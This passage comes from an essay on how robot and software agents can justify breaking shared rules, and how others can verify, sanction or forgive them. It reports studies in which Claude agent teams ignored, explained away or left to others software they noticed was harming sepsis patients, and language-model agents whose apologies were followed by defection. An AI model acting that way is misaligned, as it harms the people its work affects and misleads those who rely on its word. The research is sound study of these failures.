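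Under the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Special Vehicle Warning* (2026), an entitled vehicle sends its warning when the driver switches on the light bar, so the driver can't make the claim by radio without also making it visibly. The message includes a quality score, which is 1 if only the light bar is on and rises to 4 if the siren is also on and the vehicle is travelling at higher speed. While the vehicle is moving, it updates the warning every quarter of a second. Each update is valid for two seconds, so the warning expires soon after the light bar goes off, without a cancellation message.

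Cars normally change their certificates from time to time so that others can't track them. While the warning is active, the vehicle's software requests a block on this change, so the vehicle keeps one identity for as long as it claims priority. This makes it easier to connect the claim with what the vehicle did.

Credentials prevent almost all false claims by outsiders and burden their holders very little, but they also block honest agents who lack them. A driver taking a badly bleeding passenger to hospital has a good reason to cross a red light but no certificate. Robot A, which isn't a fire engine, has the same problem. A certificate also shows only that the sender is allowed to claim an emergency. An ambulance crew that switched on the light bar to get to lunch would pass every check, so the fleet still needs to audit credential holders.

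The warehouse could attach the credential to the evidence rather than to the robot. A sealed battery sensor could sign its readings with a key that A's navigation software can't use. A would forward the signed reading with its warning, and B could check the signature instantly. To fake a warning, a robot would have to heat the sensor, which is harder than setting a field in a message.

### Agents that are easy to copy or rename

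The calculations so far assume that the fleet can find a robot again after it makes a claim. That is reasonable for a 200-kilogram machine, but an operator of software agents, such as trading programs or coding assistants, may be able to start a hundred copies in a minute or re-register the same agent under another name.

| Device | What a new name or copy gives a pretender | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
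| Fee paid with each claim | Nothing, since every name has to pay | None needed |
| Fine after an audit | A way to leave before paying | Deposit in advance, or a liable operator |
| Quota | A fresh allowance | Count claims per operator |
| Credential | Use of the same key, if the copy includes it | Keep the key in hardware and revoke it after misuse |

In the worked example, a pretender that can abandon its name risks only the 1-point fee, so it makes a profit of 1 point by lying. Requiring a 6-point deposit with each claim restores the original condition. An honest agent gets the deposit back 98% of the time, so its average cost stays at 1.12 points. But it needs 7 points before it can signal, which may prevent a newcomer with a real emergency from signaling.

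Counting exceptions per operator prevents an operator from getting more of them by registering agents under new names. It also means that honest agents run out less often. Ten robots that share an allowance of 100 will have no exceptions left in about 4% of their emergencies, compared with 12% if each has its own allowance of 10. This advantage largely disappears if their emergencies tend to happen together, for example because all ten have the same faulty battery. Sharing also gives the operator a reason to find a robot that is using up everyone's exceptions.

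Copying can make audits more effective. If five copies of an agent tell the same lie and the fleet audits each claim with probability 20%, it has a 67% chance of auditing at least one of them. If it fines all five whenever an audit catches one, each copy's expected fine rises from 1.2 points to about 4. This works only if the fleet knows which agents are copies of one another.

We can know that without giving every agent a permanent public name. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a system that issues each vehicle many pseudonym certificates and divides the work of issuing them among several organisations to protect privacy. The system also handles reports of misbehaviour and revokes certificates, so a vehicle can lose its right to send trusted messages even though the name other drivers see keeps changing.

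The fleet has to rely on fees and deposits when a software agent has no known operator and no hardware to hold a key, because neither depends on recognising the agent later. A coding assistant could put up a deposit each time it overrides a lock on a shared file, or act under the verified account of a person or company. In the second case, the workspace would count exceptions and collect fines per account, however many copies of the assistant the account was running.

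## Judging another agent's claim

B should back out as soon as it receives A's warning, whether or not it believes A, because staying would only bring the two robots face to face. Whether to hold the deviation against A is a separate decision that can usually wait until B knows more.

### How likely the claim is to be true

Suppose that a share p of all deviations in the warehouse are justified, that honest actors always signal, and that defectors copy the signal at rate m. With p = 0.3, 100 deviations include 30 justified exceptions with a signal and 70m defections with a signal. A signalled deviation is therefore justified with probability

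p / (p + (1 − p)m).

If every defector copies the signal (m = 1), the probability that the signalling agent has a good reason stays at 0.30, so the signal gives B no information. If only one defector in ten copies it (m = 0.1), the probability rises to 0.81. Fees, fines and audits help B because they lower m.

B can also check the battery with its heat camera. Suppose the camera shows a hot battery for 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

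| Share of deviations that are justified | Defectors who copy the signal | Claim true, given the signal | Claim true, given the signal and a hot battery on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | all | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | one in ten | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | all | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | one in ten | 0.53 | 0.95 |

With a camera this good, B learns more from one look at the battery than it would from a tenfold fall in lying. Silence is also evidence that a deviation is unjustified, though not conclusive evidence. If a fifth of honest actors fail to signal, perhaps because of a broken radio, and one defector in ten signals, a silent deviation still has a 9% chance of being justified when p is 0.3.

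How sure B needs to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let r be the probability that the deviation was justified, S the cost of sanctioning a justified exception and L the cost of waiving the sanction for a defection. Sanctioning costs rS on average and waiving costs (1 − r)L, so B should waive if

r > L / (S + L).

In the ten-round game, an honest A lost 6 points to retaliation and a pretender gained 2 from a false claim. If we use these values for S and L, B should waive whenever r is above 0.25. B should therefore waive even when every defector copies the signal, because r is then 0.30. If a false claim stops the whole warehouse and causes a loss of 24 points, the threshold rises to 0.8, and B should waive only if lying is very rare or it can check the battery.

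This rule takes p and m as fixed, but they depend on how observers behave. If B waives every sanction at r = 0.30, more robots will find it worthwhile to defect and falsely claim a fire, p will fall below 0.25, and B's leniency will become a mistake. L should therefore include the lies that a waiver encourages. B could also replace the fleet-wide p with a figure for A alone, based on how reliable A's past claims were.

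### Four kinds of disobedience

In a fleet with a manager, the manager can judge the claim instead of B. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an institution that handles violations for all agents. It calls an intentional violation "disobedience" and distinguishes four kinds.

In a direct violation, an agent breaks a norm because it hopes to get away with it or thinks the gain is worth the penalty. For example, a house robot might go to its charging station instead of fetching its owner a third beer, since the owner may be too drunk to notice. An example of a justified exception is a robot guide dog that refuses a command to cross a road because a car is running the red light.

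Civil disobedience is a public violation meant to change the norm. For example, activists post images of women's breasts on a platform that bans such images, to promote self-examination for cancer and acceptance of breastfeeding, and they accept that the platform will ban them. A troll also wants an audience but has no cause, as when a car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show the world that fines don't matter to the rich.

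| Type | Argument the agent offers | Does it want others to know? | Attitude to the sanction | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | No justification | No | Wants to avoid it | Sanction, and check the monitoring |
| Justified exception | Justification | Indifferent | Expects none | Record the breach, waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Explanation of why the norm should change | Yes | Accepts it | Sanction, and record a case for reform |
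| Trolling | None | Yes | Seeks it | Sanction, and keep it out of the reform process |
| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | Usually a milder response, and clearer information |

An excuse here means that obeying was outside the agent's control, whereas a justification defends a choice.

The institution works in three stages:

1. It monitors. Every event it observes becomes a case with the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence, the actor's account and any argument the actor gives. The institution works out which norms applied and which of them the act broke. If something is missing or inconsistent, a triage step tries to fill the gap and records what it changed. The institution then decides whether to grant a waiver.
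2. It classifies. Each breach gets exactly one type. If new evidence changes the type later, the institution records the change instead of overwriting the old entry.
3. It responds with the procedure for that type.

Once the institution has established a breach, it can grant a waiver only if three conditions are met. The actor must offer a justification. The justification must be valid, which means at least that it bears on the breach, fits the recorded account, and isn't contradicted by highly reliable evidence. The enforcement policy must also allow a waiver for this breach in these circumstances. Slavkovik and colleagues keep that policy separate from the norms, so granting a waiver doesn't change the norm.

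A breach that fits no other type counts as a direct violation and gets a sanction. If the institution can't validate a claim, the claim has no effect. The following table shows how the procedure applies to A, assuming that the fleet's policy allows waivers for fire risks.

| Case | What the institution finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A truthfully reports a hot battery | A's log and B's camera agree | Justified exception, waiver |
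| A falsely reports one, and B's camera shows a cold battery | Reliable evidence contradicts A | Direct violation, sanction |
| A falsely reports one, and nobody has a camera or a log | Nothing contradicts A | Justified exception, waiver |
| A says nothing, but its log shows 71 °C | Triage can add the reading and a reason to the case | Possibly a justified exception |
| A says nothing, and there is no log | The reason stays unknown | Direct violation unless evidence turns up |

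The third case is the worrying one because, although the default is strict, the minimum test accepts any consistent story that nobody can disprove. A fleet could demand positive evidence instead, but it would then punish an honest robot whose log burned with its load. The threshold L/(S + L) can help the fleet choose between the two tests. The minimum test may be enough for a claim that only delays B, but a claim that closes the warehouse should need a signed sensor reading.

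The order of the tests also creates a loophole, because the classifier looks for a valid excuse before it considers the other types. The house robot's battery really was low, so if it gave recharging as its excuse, it could be classified as an unintentional violator, even though Slavkovik and colleagues use the robot as an example of direct disobedience.

### Protest is not an exception

The institution counts a violation as civil disobedience only if the agent declares it publicly, gives a valid explanation, presents it as a protest against the norm and shows that it accepts the sanction. Being seen breaking the norm isn't enough, because a witness can't establish that the agent wanted reform. Slavkovik and colleagues draw these conditions from the literature on human protest, which also expects dissidents to break only the norms they object to.

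Suppose A's operator believes that the one-way rule is dangerous because it sends damaged batteries past the packing stations. A robot that drove against the arrows with a harmless load, announced why and accepted the penalty would be protesting the rule. A, which is carrying a leaking battery, is claiming an exception to a rule it otherwise accepts. A fleet needs separate codes for protests and exception claims, since B can check whether a battery is leaking but can't check an opinion about traffic rules.

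Singh and Singh treated protest as one of four grounds that can make a deviation defensible. Slavkovik and colleagues would penalize it even when the cause is good. The penalty is useful because a dissident who accepts it shows sincerity, and an agent that was merely in a hurry would gain nothing by pretending to protest. But their design sends only protests to the people who revise the norms. It treats exceptions as leaving the norms unchanged, although twenty waivers for leaking batteries would be better evidence that the warehouse needs an emergency route than one protest would be.

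Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested the design empirically. They argue that they would have learned no more from a toy system in a narrow domain than they did from conceptual analysis. They also assume a single set of norms and an infallible institution, and they don't address the agent's right to contest a decision, which they leave to future work. In a warehouse, that right matters most when data from a faulty camera contradicts a true claim.

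The philosopher Bernard Gert calls a violation strongly justifiable if all impartial agents would publicly allow it and weakly justifiable if only some would. An institution settles a weakly justifiable case by decree. Without one, observers may disagree indefinitely about whether the violation was justified.

### Reputation among strangers

Game theorists study judgement without a central authority as indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In the standard model, a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse. The two may never meet again, but observers rate the donor as good or bad, and later donors act on that rating.

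Observers have to tell justified refusals to help from unjustified ones. In research on indirect reciprocity, a "justified defection" is a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. This is narrower than a justified exception to a norm, because the reason lies in the recipient's record and the agent refusing doesn't have to announce it.

The next table shows four rules for rating a donor, as set out in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024). The last column comes from simulations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). In those simulations, everyone shared the same ratings, and the recipient of help gained five times what the donor gave up.

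| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good one | Helps a bad one | Refuses a bad one | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Image scoring, like tit-for-tat, takes only the act into account, so donors who refuse to help bad recipients, as the rule requires, damage their own reputations. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) quantify this problem in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. When ratings ignore the donor's own earlier reputation and donors help only the good, a good reputation is worth b in the long run, the same as receiving help once more. Leaving errors aside, a donor who helps a bad recipient under image scoring loses c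 but keeps a reputation worth b, so it ends up b − c better off than if it had refused. Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps its good reputation. If it helped instead, it would lose c under simple standing, and both c and its good reputation under stern judging.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the rules that use the donor's action and both parties' reputations. They found eight that sustain cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies, now known as the "leading eight", which include simple standing and stern judging. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, under all eight rules good donors help good recipients, anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, good donors may refuse bad recipients without losing their good reputation, and bad donors can recover theirs by helping good recipients. The rules differ on whether a good donor may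 help a bad recipient (two options) and on what should happen when two bad players meet (four options), which gives eight combinations.

All eight rules would rate A as bad, because B is in good standing and A harmed it to get B's battery out. None of the rules has an input for a fire, so the most successful norms in this literature would treat a justified exception as a defection. A fleet would have to add the actor's claim as another input, and rate an actor as good if it wronged a good agent for a reason that observers have validated.

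### People and language models as judges

People do not clearly accept even the kind of justification that the theory includes. In the scenario experiments in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), people rated a refusal to help a bad recipient as neither good nor bad and withheld judgement. A later study, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, found that acceptance depended on the donor's existing reputation. This is reasonable if observers use the donor's record to estimate whether its motive was good, but it also means that a newcomer with a real emergency will get less credit than a familiar robot making the same claim.

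Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to rate donors in 43,200 short scenarios. With one exception, the models generally agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but their ratings of refusing one varied widely. In most model families, larger and newer models moved from image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, towards simple standing, which accepts refusing a bad recipient. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns helping a bad recipient. Nearly all the models' ratings also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and varied more with the setting.

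These models are old now, and the rankings have probably changed. The disagreement would still be a problem for any fleet whose robots run on models from different suppliers, because two robots could see the same act, know the same facts and rate A differently. Instructions don't reliably fix this. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which ignores the reason for a refusal. A fleet's operator should therefore write down the rating rule instead of asking each robot to promote cooperation.

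### How private opinions diverge

The leading eight strategies sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues gave each simulated player its own list of good and bad players. Each player saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what it saw.

One mistake can then spread even if every robot applies the same rule correctly afterwards. Suppose robot C wrongly believes that D lied about a fire, and refuses to make way for D. B, which trusts D, sees the refusal and lowers its rating of C. When B later refuses to make way for C, robots that still trust C lower their rating of B.

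Under stern judging, ratings eventually became random. Under another of the leading eight, all players came to regard everyone as bad. Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate more successful ones, in a population that also included players who always helped and players who never did. Four of the leading eight, including simple standing and stern judging, almost disappeared. Only three sustained any cooperation. The best was "consistent standing", which forbids a good donor to help a bad recipient but lets two bad players recover by helping each other. Players used it 89% of the time, but even where it was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

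Generosity helped tit-for-tat, but making observers more forgiving can make their judgments less accurate. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested this with one of the three surviving rules. With 5% misperception, players who followed the rule regarded each other as bad 11.6% of the time, because early disagreements had caused further ones. When each player also turned a bad rating into a good one with probability 5%, bad ratings among these players rose to 12.5%, because a player who forgives a defector and helps it looks wrong to players who haven't forgiven it. The share of defectors with a good rating also rose, from 7.5% to 13.9%.

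A waiver protects A and B only if the other robots know about it, so B should tell them that it has forgiven A and why. If C hasn't heard about the battery, it will see B cooperating with a robot that broke the rules, and under a strict norm it will hold that against B.

Leniency is different when everyone shares it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on learning agents, uses the simple standing rule in some settings because that rule lets a learner refuse to cooperate with a known defector and still earn a good signal.

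### What shared information restores

Murase and Hilbe proved that when observers' opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. In their explanation, Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Alice's future depends on what Charlie thinks, but if their opinions are independent, her own view of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's. She does best either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on whether her reputation is worth what she gives up by helping. She therefore has no reason to distinguish between good and bad recipients, as the whole system relies on her to do.

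Watching the same event doesn't always bring opinions together. In one model, all players watched every interaction but judged it privately. Their opinions stayed closely aligned under the simple standing rule, but under the stern judging rule they agreed no more than independent opinions would. If two stern judges disagree about Bob, then seeing Alice help him makes them disagree about Alice too.

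Talking does help. Let h be the share of good ratings and h_G the probability that one player rates somebody as good, given that another player does. In a model of gossip that Murase and Hilbe analyse,

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ),

where τ measures how long players exchange opinions between observations. The factor e^(−τ) is the share of disagreement that remains, compared with independent opinions. With their 2% rate of rating errors, their equations give the following results for stern judging. If there is no gossip, players rate each other as good only 50% of the time. If gossip halves the disagreement, this rises to 87.5%, and if it removes nine-tenths, to 97.5%. When help is worth five times its cost, gossip has to remove only about a tenth of the disagreement for cooperation to become stable, but so little gossip leaves the share of good ratings at about 56%.

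The best rule for rating other agents depends on whether agents share reputations. Pires and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, Llama 3.3 70B made judgements that produced the most cooperation when everyone shared reputations, but almost none when everyone kept private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation with shared reputations, but cooperation fell much less without them.

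*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip among language-model agents that pursued their own interests and never met the same partner twice. After each donation game, the recipient broadcast a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Without gossip, agents built on the four reasoning models never cooperated, and the most cooperative chat model did so in 36% of rounds. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% across eight models, though some averages are rough because the researchers ran each setting only five times.

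When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agents' messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant, and several models still did worse after agreeing. The agents also coped fairly well with two colluding defectors who praised each other and slandered the rest. Most models compared the gossip with their own experience and earned higher payoffs than the colluders.

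But no agent in this game had an emergency, and each report came from the party that had gained or lost by the donor's choice. In the warehouse, the report would come from B, which has just lost time and may not have seen the battery. If B broadcasts "A drove the wrong way and blocked me", the gossip will lead everyone to the same wrong verdict. To prevent this, A's reason has to accompany B's complaint.

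The robots in the fleet also need to agree on whether to accept A's reason. Suppose B and C check a true claim separately, and each accepts it with probability 0.8. They will then disagree about A 32% of the time. A single entry in a shared log removes the disagreement, but if that entry wrongly rejects the claim, every robot will shun A. The log therefore needs recorded corrections, which Slavkovik and colleagues provide for, and a right of appeal, which they leave out.

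### Who has to respond

Sharing a claim with everyone creates another problem, because each observer may assume that somebody else will check it. If ten robots hear A's warning and each checks it with probability 10%, about 35% of such warnings will go unchecked. One robot assigned to check the warnings would do better even if it missed 25% of them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

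Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how well its members behave alone.

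Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it.

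This figure probably deserves some caution. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The agents were also building software, not judging each other's claims, so applying the figure to A and B is an inference.

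The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety and the authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The written requirements alone helped modestly and hardly changed how often agents tested the system. They seem to have made agents more cautious without making anyone responsible. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

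In a second setting, where teams wrote consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. This suggests that the judge should be separate from the agents whose work a violation disrupts.

A fleet could assign these jobs by rule in advance. The nearest robot with a heat camera, here B, checks the battery and records what it sees. The fleet manager decides on the waiver, because B has lost time and shouldn't judge its own complaint. If the manager doesn't answer, a named deputy takes over. B also needs the authority to act on what it finds, for example by closing the aisle if the battery is worse than A reported. Every other robot can then keep out of the way and wait for the decision, knowing that B is checking the claim.

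## Repairing cooperation afterwards

Once A has handed over its load at the fireproof container, it sends its end marker and drives with the arrows again. This is fairly easy, and PAVE's agents did it within about a minute. But B has still lost time, and it may not have received an explanation if A's radio failed or the battery caught fire before A could send anything. In that case, whatever A sends B afterwards also has to serve as the deviation signal.

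A late explanation can still prevent most of the damage to cooperation. In the ten-round game, if B believes A's explanation before round 4, it works as well as a warning, and A finishes with 32 points and B with 27. If the explanation arrives after B has retaliated once, and both robots cooperate from then on, each finishes with 29 points, 3 more than if the feud had continued.

B therefore scores 2 points more by retaliating once and then forgiving A than by forgiving A immediately. A can remove this motive by giving B the 3 points that B lost in round 3, on condition that B cooperates in round 4. B then finishes with 30 points and A with 29.

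### Admitting fault or denying it

A justification denies fault, so if A justifies turning round, B should expect it to do the same with the next leaking battery. An apology admits fault and suggests that A won't do it again. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology*, a work of philosophy, holds that someone who forgives puts the offence aside and trusts the wrongdoer not to repeat it. It also argues that other things, such as compassion, can justify forgiveness, but only an apology can earn it. If A was right to turn round but apologises for it, it will seem to have broken its word when it rightly does so again a month later.

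A may still owe an apology for part of what it did.

| What happened | How A accounts for turning round | What A or its operator apologises for | What B should expect next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery leaked, A warned B | Justification | Nothing | A turns round and warns B |
| Battery leaked, A forgot to warn B | Justification | The missing warning | A turns round, but warns B |
| Battery leaked after the operator skipped a check | Justification | The skipped check | Fewer leaks |
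| Faulty sensor, no leak | Justified by the reading, but A withdraws the claim of a leak | Nothing, if the sensor had passed its last check | A turns round on a dangerous reading from a repaired sensor |
| No emergency, A was late | No justification | The whole deviation | A keeps to the arrows |

People also say "sorry" to be polite, without admitting fault. A worker will understand "Sorry for the delay" that way, but a program that treats "sorry" as an admission of fault may lower A's rating. Messages between robots should therefore have one field for fault and another for the harm done.

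When an agent explains itself to people, an apology for the inconvenience seems worth including. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which explanations repaired trust better when the robot also apologised. It cites another in which people trusted a robot more if it tried to fix its failure, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials sometimes worked worse than no attempt at repair. These results don't count against justifications, because a robot that denies responsibility disputes that the failure was its own, whereas A agrees that it drove the wrong way and defends the choice. Malle and Phillips found that this kind of defence restored trust.

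These repairs have limits. *When Robots Say No* describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which robots broke trust several times. None of the apologies, denials, promises or explanations brought trust back to its original level, though the next violation may have come too soon for trust to recover. The paper also cites an experiment in which people could follow a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. More of them followed if the robot had tried to repair their trust during its violation than if it had tried afterwards. A should therefore explain itself during the deviation if it can, even if it has to repeat the explanation afterwards.

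### What an apology has to cost

Tit-for-tat players can apologise only by letting the other player retaliate. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) consider this an inefficient way to settle a conflict, and study players who instead pay the victim before the next round. An apology that requires no sacrifice would be cheap talk, as Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) note of a bare "I'm sorry". They suggest that a wrongdoer can make a sacrifice by offering compensation, or by cancelling important business to deliver the apology.

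In the model of Han and colleagues, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. After each round, another follows with probability ω, and a move goes wrong with probability α. A strategy called COMA tries to keep cooperation going:

1. Before the first round, it proposes an agreement to cooperate, and pays ε to set it up.
2. If either player defects while the other cooperates, the defector is supposed to apologise by paying the other γ.
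3. If the defector doesn't apologise, it pays a penalty δ and the relationship ends.

"Fake committers" accept the agreement, defect in every round and apologise each time. Defecting saves such a player c and the apology costs it γ, so cheating pays if γ is less than c. The exact condition also takes account of the cost of setting up the agreement:

γ > c + 3ε(1 − ω) / (4(1 − 2α)).

Above this threshold, COMA is more likely to displace fake committers in an evolving population than to be displaced by them. With the values in Han and colleagues' main example (c = 1, ε = 1, ω = 0.9 and α = 0.05), an apology has to cost more than about 1.08.

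"Fake apologisers" accept apologies from others but never apologise for their own defections. Requiring larger apologies doesn't stop them, so the agreement needs a penalty for refusing to apologise. With b = 2 and γ = 2, the corresponding condition requires a penalty above 2.15. Han and colleagues set it at 2.5 and simulated 100 players who tended to imitate more successful ones. The population spent 75% of its time with everyone playing COMA. When they removed the agreement and its penalty, honest apologisers prevailed only 23% of the time and fake apologisers 48%. Without a penalty, honest apologisers can resist fake ones only if b is more than six times c, and when cooperation is that valuable, ordinary tit-for-tat also does well.

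Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, let players choose what to do after an agreement breaks down. When nobody could apologise, the most successful players took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. Apologies changed this, but only at the right price. With c = 1, b = 2 and a penalty of 4, the results were as follows:

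- Below 1, players who defected and apologised in every round took over, and cooperation fell below its level in a population that couldn't apologise at all.
- Between 1 and 4, players who cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others did best.
- Above 4, these players gradually lost their advantage. With a 10% error rate, revenge became the better strategy at about 7.

A player has little reason to give up more for an apology than it would lose if the agreement ended. That loss includes future cooperation as well as the penalty, which is probably why apologies somewhat above 4 still worked. When players could choose their own terms, those who demanded a larger apology than they offered always did badly.

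To find the lower limit for the two robots, suppose A defects in every round and apologises each time by transferring points, and B always forgives A.

| Transfer | A's score per round | B's score per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

If robot A transfers less than 2 points to robot B after each offence, A gains more by offending repeatedly than the 3 points per round that each robot gets from honest cooperation. If the transfer is between 1 and 2 points, B also has a reason to accept the apologies, because it would get only 1 point per round if it refused them and both robots defected from then on. A transfer of more than 2 points makes repeated offending unprofitable, and one of 3 points leaves B no worse off than if A had cooperated.

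Accepting an apology that doesn't lower the apologizer's payoff has the same effect in these models as forgiving without an apology, so selfish players can exploit it as they exploit generous tit-for-tat. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that such forgiveness fails if cooperation isn't valuable enough or if exploiters already dominate the population.

In these models, agents apologize for accidents, but A defects deliberately and will do so again in the next emergency. Under Han and colleagues' rules, A would look like a fake committer that cheats very rarely. Requiring a sacrifice with each apology stops a robot from treating every small delay as an exception, but it can't show that the battery was leaking.

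### Paying or proving

O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, concludes from several such models that an apology works only if it requires a sacrifice, is hard to fake, or both. The same sacrifice can deter a faker but not an honest player, because the honest player returns to a long period of cooperation, while a faker that defects in the next round gains from only that round before it has to make the sacrifice again.

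Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, examined how much payoff apologisers must give up for apologies to work when fakers don't always succeed. Their honest players cooperate until a partner defects, but apologise for their own accidental defections and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers always defect and always apologise, and each of their apologies has a fixed probability of being believed. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with matches of 20 rounds on average and an error rate of 1%, and recorded how often honest apologisers took over instead of plain defectors.

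In a game where mutual cooperation earns 2 points per round, honest apology was most likely to evolve at a cost of 0.4 points when fakers succeeded 95% of the time, and 0.2 points when they succeeded 90% of the time. At lower success rates, any cost made honest apology less likely to evolve, because it hurt honest players without doing much more to stop fakers. Costs that fell more heavily on fakers always helped. A fleet can therefore require smaller payments if it gets better at checking claims, and it should preferably charge robots whose logs don't support their claims.

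*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) reaches similar conclusions from a model in which people see the outcome of someone's behaviour but are unsure what kind of partner that person is. The model predicts that people apologise more in long relationships, early in relationships and when partners are well matched. The first prediction fits O'Connor's reasoning, since partners with a longer future together have more to gain from an apology. Early on, partners know little about each other, so an apology probably changes their opinions more.

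In a plain-language account on VoxEU, an economics website, Ho compares ways of saying sorry. An apology with flowers works better the more the flowers cost. "It wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective because anyone can easily say it, but it can work with proof that would be hard to fake. A justification has the same weakness, so A needs to attach its signed temperature readings. If it can, a payment matters less as evidence and mainly makes up for B's lost time.

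### What four commercial models did after defecting

The models show which apologies could sustain cooperation, but a robot that runs on a language model may not apologise or forgive that way. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 8,640 two-agent games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3.

The researchers made up the round that the agents could apologise for, telling them that both had cooperated, one had defected, or both had defected. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, messages and reasons, both agents chose one final move. In 7,680 of the games, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised in it.

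GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude sometimes apologised after cooperating, and Mistral nearly always apologised when it was the victim. The next table shows how often agents cooperated after an apology in the games without compensation. The figures in brackets are for games in which the first agent didn't apologise, and appear only where there were enough of those games to compare.

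| Model | First agent had defected alone: its next move | Same case: its partner's next move | Both had defected: first agent's next move | Same case: its partner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.73 (0.41) | 0.76 (0.46) | 0.79 (0.51) | 0.87 (0.62) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.49 (0.94) | 0.50 (0.76) |

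GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly did their part, but the agents they had defected against often retaliated anyway, as B does in round 4 of the feud. When both agents had defected, neither had an unanswered defection to retaliate for, and both went back to cooperating almost every time.

Mistral's apologies poorly predicted what it would do next. After being the victim, it cooperated in about a fifth of games. In the 30 such games where the prompt included no earlier round, both agents apologised and then defected every time. Claude also cooperated less often after apologising as the victim (0.48) than after not apologising (0.68).

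The stated reason didn't help much either. When Claude had defected alone and gave repairing trust as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of games. When Mistral gave the same reason in the same situation, both cooperated in only about 23%.

### When the apology came with a payment

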